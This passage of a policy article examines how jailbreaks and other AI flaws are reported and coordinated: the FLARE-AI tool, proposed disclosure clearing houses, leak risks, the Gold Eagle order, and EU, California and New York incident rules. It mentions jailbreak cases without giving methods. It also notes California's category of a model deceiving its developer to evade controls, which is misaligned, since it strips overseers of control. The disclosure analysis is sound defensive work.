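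A wrong answer at the start of the form could still send a report to the wrong people. The paper's sample report, on the theft of an OpenAI model's last layer, records that real-world harm has occurred and rates the severity as high. The team behind the attack had OpenAI's permission and deleted the data. If the people who designed the form can describe a controlled experiment as a harmful incident, less experienced reporters probably will too. A researcher with an embargoed flaw should check the list of recipients before sending anything, because some of the databases exist to publish reports.

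### Who has agreed to receive reports?

The FLARE-AI team worked on the tool with CERT/CC, MITRE (a non-profit that helps run the CVE system), the AI Incident Database, the OECD and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Longpre and colleagues write that several of these organisations have committed to connect to the tool's routing system. CERT/CC is the clearest case, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the version released in July 2026 sends submissions directly into CERT/CC's coordination process.

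Advising on a form is a much smaller commitment than promising to answer the reports sent through it, and FLARE-AI can also email developers that have promised nothing. If it emailed a researcher's report of a Grok jailbreak to xAI's safety address, the report would reach the same mailbox from which Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. The researcher would save time on paperwork, and if she also copied in CERT/CC, an outside body would know that xAI had been warned.

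The team hasn't yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports, helps recipients sort them faster or improves coordination. Its evidence so far comes from consultations with 49 experts, mostly from North America and Europe. Some were security researchers who used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. They identified confusing terms and missing options, which the team corrected. This is good evidence that people can fill in the form, but not that developers will fix more flaws because of it.

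If the tool succeeds, it could receive too many reports. Security researchers warned the team that near-identical reports, differing by a few words in the prompt, could flood the system. They suggested software that recognises reports with similar meanings as well as exact copies. The form also makes it easy to send the same worthless report to 20 organisations.

FLARE-AI doesn't set an embargo, grade the flaw or settle a dispute over publication. Those jobs would need an organisation with people in it.

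### Two proposals for a coordinator

Before they built the tool, Longpre and many of the same researchers proposed a wider scheme in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which has 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields. Under this scheme, researchers would write standard flaw reports and follow clear rules of engagement. Developers would offer them a safe harbour and run programmes that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports to everyone affected and manage the timing of publication.

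FLARE-AI supplies the standard report and some of the routing. The center would also make judgements, for example about whether a company that builds on someone else's model needs to know of a flaw before the public does. The summary does not specify who would run the center. Bugcrowd has a commercial interest in part of the scheme because it sells bounty programmes and suggests platforms like its own for the reporting channel.

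In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed a narrower but more powerful body, a clearing house for jailbreaks. It would accept reports all year from users and outside researchers whose identity it had checked. Its staff would grade each jailbreak on a single scale that all the frontier developers had helped write, and outside specialists would judge whether an answer about, say, a pathogen was actually dangerous.

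The clearing house would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for the developers to make a reasonable repair. It could also host shared data for training safety classifiers, so that one company's discovery improved another's defences. When the embargo ended, it would help the finder publish with credit and would pay her a bounty funded by the participating developers.

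The clearing house would also publish totals for each model, showing how many jailbreaks people had found, how serious they were and how long they took to fix. This would provide much of the information missing under private reporting, where the public learns of outcomes only by chance. But the totals could mislead, because they depend partly on how much testing each model gets. If 1,000 people test one model and report 40 jailbreaks, while 50 people test another and report ten, the first model may well be safer despite its higher total. The totals would be more useful if the clearing house also estimated how many people had tried to jailbreak each model and for how long.

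The identity checks are a problem for some finders. A researcher who broke a developer's terms of use may not want to give her name to an organisation that the developer helps to fund. CERT/CC and FLARE-AI both allow anonymous reports. A clearing house could do the same and require identification only for payment or for access to other people's findings.

Until the new body exists, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to let a researcher appeal to an independent expert if she thinks her jailbreak was graded too low. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count the case in its published totals. A single developer could make this modest change now, and it would expose systematic undergrading without revealing any prompts.

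### Cost, leaks and consent

A clearing house would need funding. Checking a report about biological weapons takes specialists, secure computers and access to the models, and most submissions may be duplicates or mistakes. Developers are the obvious funders because they benefit from the work, but a body that depends on them might hesitate to publish an embarrassing total. Fixed contributions agreed years ahead would reduce that risk, as would public money, although a government with its own interest in secrecy could also put pressure on the body.

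Leaks are a more serious objection, because each additional recipient makes it more likely that someone will mishandle a report. If each of ten recipients independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking it during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why an embargo covering a whole industry is weaker than one covering a single company.

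A clearing house would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks, which would be far more valuable to an attacker than any single one. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that gathering flaw reports in one place creates a target, which is one reason FLARE-AI doesn't store them. A clearing house would find it harder to avoid storing reports, because it would have to test, compare and grade them.

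Government bodies have the same problem. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reports that the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network took some systems offline after an intruder got into them, and that the CIA and FBI had also suffered recent breaches. Nothing suggests that the intruders obtained AI flaw reports, but an attacker who can get into those agencies' systems could probably get into a small non-profit's.

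The risk is manageable if the clearing house holds and sends as little as possible. It could keep the exact prompts on computers with no internet connection, delete the dangerous answers once specialists had graded them, and send each developer only what it needed. If a jailbreak worked on three models, full details would go to three recipients rather than ten. Developers already hold similar collections, so keeping a single report secret doesn't mean that it is safe.

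The hardest problem is that a clearing house couldn't make a developer accept a report, repair a flaw or release researchers from their NDAs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave make the same point about FLARE-AI, which depends on companies choosing to take part. When a vendor won't cooperate, CERT/CC publishes the flaw, but the threat of publication is weak when the finding helps people build weapons, as with Barton-Cooper's report to xAI.

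An independent body could still publish that it had sent a critical report to a named company on a given date and that the flaw remained unrepaired after 90 days. This would put some pressure on the company while revealing very little to attackers. Customers could also demand that their suppliers take part, or a law could require it.

An embargo can't bind governments so easily. After Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. Anthropic says it didn't have the evidence when the directive arrived. A clearing house that notified developers and governments at the same time would ensure that the developer had the evidence too, but it wouldn't guarantee the developer time to respond.

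### What developers tell one another

Developers could do part of this work without a new organisation. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement already lets its members warn one another about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to share data for improving safeguards too, much as companies share crash data from self-driving cars.

The members don't appear to have published how many jailbreaks they have shared under the agreement, how quickly they shared them, or whether a warning ever led another company to change its safeguards. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Private exchanges would leave little evidence, so members may share more than is publicly known. But companies also have competitive reasons not to share, since a warning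 reveals their own weakness and saves a rival some work.

Even if members used the agreement often, it would connect only those companies, and a finder couldn't check whether her report had reached any of them. Publishing a yearly count of shared reports would be an easy way for members to earn finders' trust, and it would reveal nothing useful to attackers.

### The American clearing house for software bugs

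The US government now has an AI clearing house, but it handles software vulnerabilities rather than flaws in AI models. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form a body that "coordinates and deconflicts scanning for software vulnerabilities", checks the results, and helps to distribute patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

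The administration launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The law firm alert *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) describes Gold Eagle's purpose as handling the many software bugs that AI models now find. If Claude finds a bug in a bank's payment system, the bug belongs in Gold Eagle. If someone evades Claude's safeguards and gets it to write an attack on the bank, the bug in the payment system still qualifies, but the order doesn't mention the jailbreak.

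The order creates no duty to report anything. A separate section invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before other trusted partners get them. That section can't be used to create a licensing requirement. Officials might discover jailbreaks during that period, but the order doesn't specify whom they should tell.

An independent researcher may not be able to use Gold Eagle. It was not open to the public in early August, and it was unclear who beyond government and critical infrastructure would eventually get access, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative*. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that, at the launch, the administration hadn't specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Experts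 interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but expected the programme to help organisations decide what to patch first.

Companies also have legal reasons to hesitate. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, reported a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank's submissions could expose it to regulators or lawsuits. The main legal protections for sharing such information come from a 2015 law. As of July, Congress had authorised them only until 30 September 2026, according to the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. A company that wants to share a bug after that date first needs to check whether Congress has renewed them. An AI developer taking part in a jailbreak clearing house would have the same legal worries.

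Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks even if they have harmed nobody, which the order doesn't require. But Anthropic decides which ones are significant, has set no deadline, and hasn't promised to tell the public.

### Incident reporting in the EU, California and New York

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

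The voluntary Code of Practice, which also protects some outside evaluators, sets specific deadlines for what counts as "undue delay". A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to send its first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm. The developer then sends updates and a final report.

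A jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm doesn't meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, but the AI Office might still learn about it another way. Signatories give the office a report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and they promise to update it if they have reason to think that explanation has been materially undermined. A universal jailbreak that defeats the main safeguard against biological misuse could well undermine it, though a narrow one probably wouldn't. The developer is the first to judge whether it has.

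California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers fewer events. Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition covers:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law reserves for events such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
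- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its own developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The last item requires no harm, so California's legislators accepted that a warning sign can be worth reporting. But it covers only deception by the model, which excludes jailbreaks, where the user deceives the model. A jailbreak that contributed to a single death would not normally count under the first item either, although the EU would expect a report within ten days.

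SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public. Few other rules let outsiders report a flaw to an official body that the developer doesn't control. This doesn't help much with a jailbreak, because the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident applies.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The legislature's first version, in 2025, counted a critical failure of a model's technical controls as an incident if it was clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so a serious jailbreak might have qualified. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the law much closer to California's, and a harmless jailbreak probably doesn't count under the final version.

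| Rule | What the developer must report | Recipient | Deadline | Does a harmless jailbreak count? | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (June 2026) | Nothing; companies may share software bugs | Gold Eagle | None | No | No duty to publish reports |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incidents | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay; two to 15 days under the Code | No, though it may require an updated risk report | No duty to publish each incident |
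| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No | Anonymised yearly totals, starting in 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incidents | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Probably not | Yearly reports by the office |

These laws give the public much less information than they give officials. California exempts individual incident reports from its public records law. Large developers do have to publish their safety frameworks, including the thresholds at which they consider a model potentially catastrophic, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) sets out. Readers can learn from a framework how a company plans to handle dangerous models, but not whether someone recently got past the safeguards.

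It is reasonable to keep harmless jailbreaks out of incident laws, because every model has some and a duty to report each one within 72 hours would overwhelm a small state office with trivial findings. A better rule would cover only jailbreaks above a set severity, such as universal ones that give real help with weapons or attacks on infrastructure. That requires an agreed severity scale, and the one for cyber jailbreaks is a draft that its developers are still working on. Until legislators have a scale they trust, reporting laws will cover the most dangerous flaws only after someone has used them.

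### When the developer is the one who has to tell

In most of the cases so far, an outsider knew of a flaw and had to decide whether to tell the developer or the public. In the Medicare case, OpenAI itself had something to disclose. The access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, happened in June 2026. OpenAI discovered it in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September.

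The notice therefore came at least ten days after the discovery, and possibly almost six weeks after. A 72-hour limit like New York's would have expired by 3 September. OpenAI would have met a 15-day limit like California's only if it made the discovery on or after 26 August. Both limits start when a developer discovers an incident, so neither would have counted the weeks between June and August, when the Australian government had no warning.

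A faster deadline under those laws might not have helped Australia, because neither law requires reports to go to the affected foreign government. Reports under SB 53 go to an office in California, and reports under the RAISE Act will go to one in New York. An outsider who finds a flaw in a government system is normally expected to tell the system's owner promptly, and a developer that learns its own product was involved has at least as much reason to do so.
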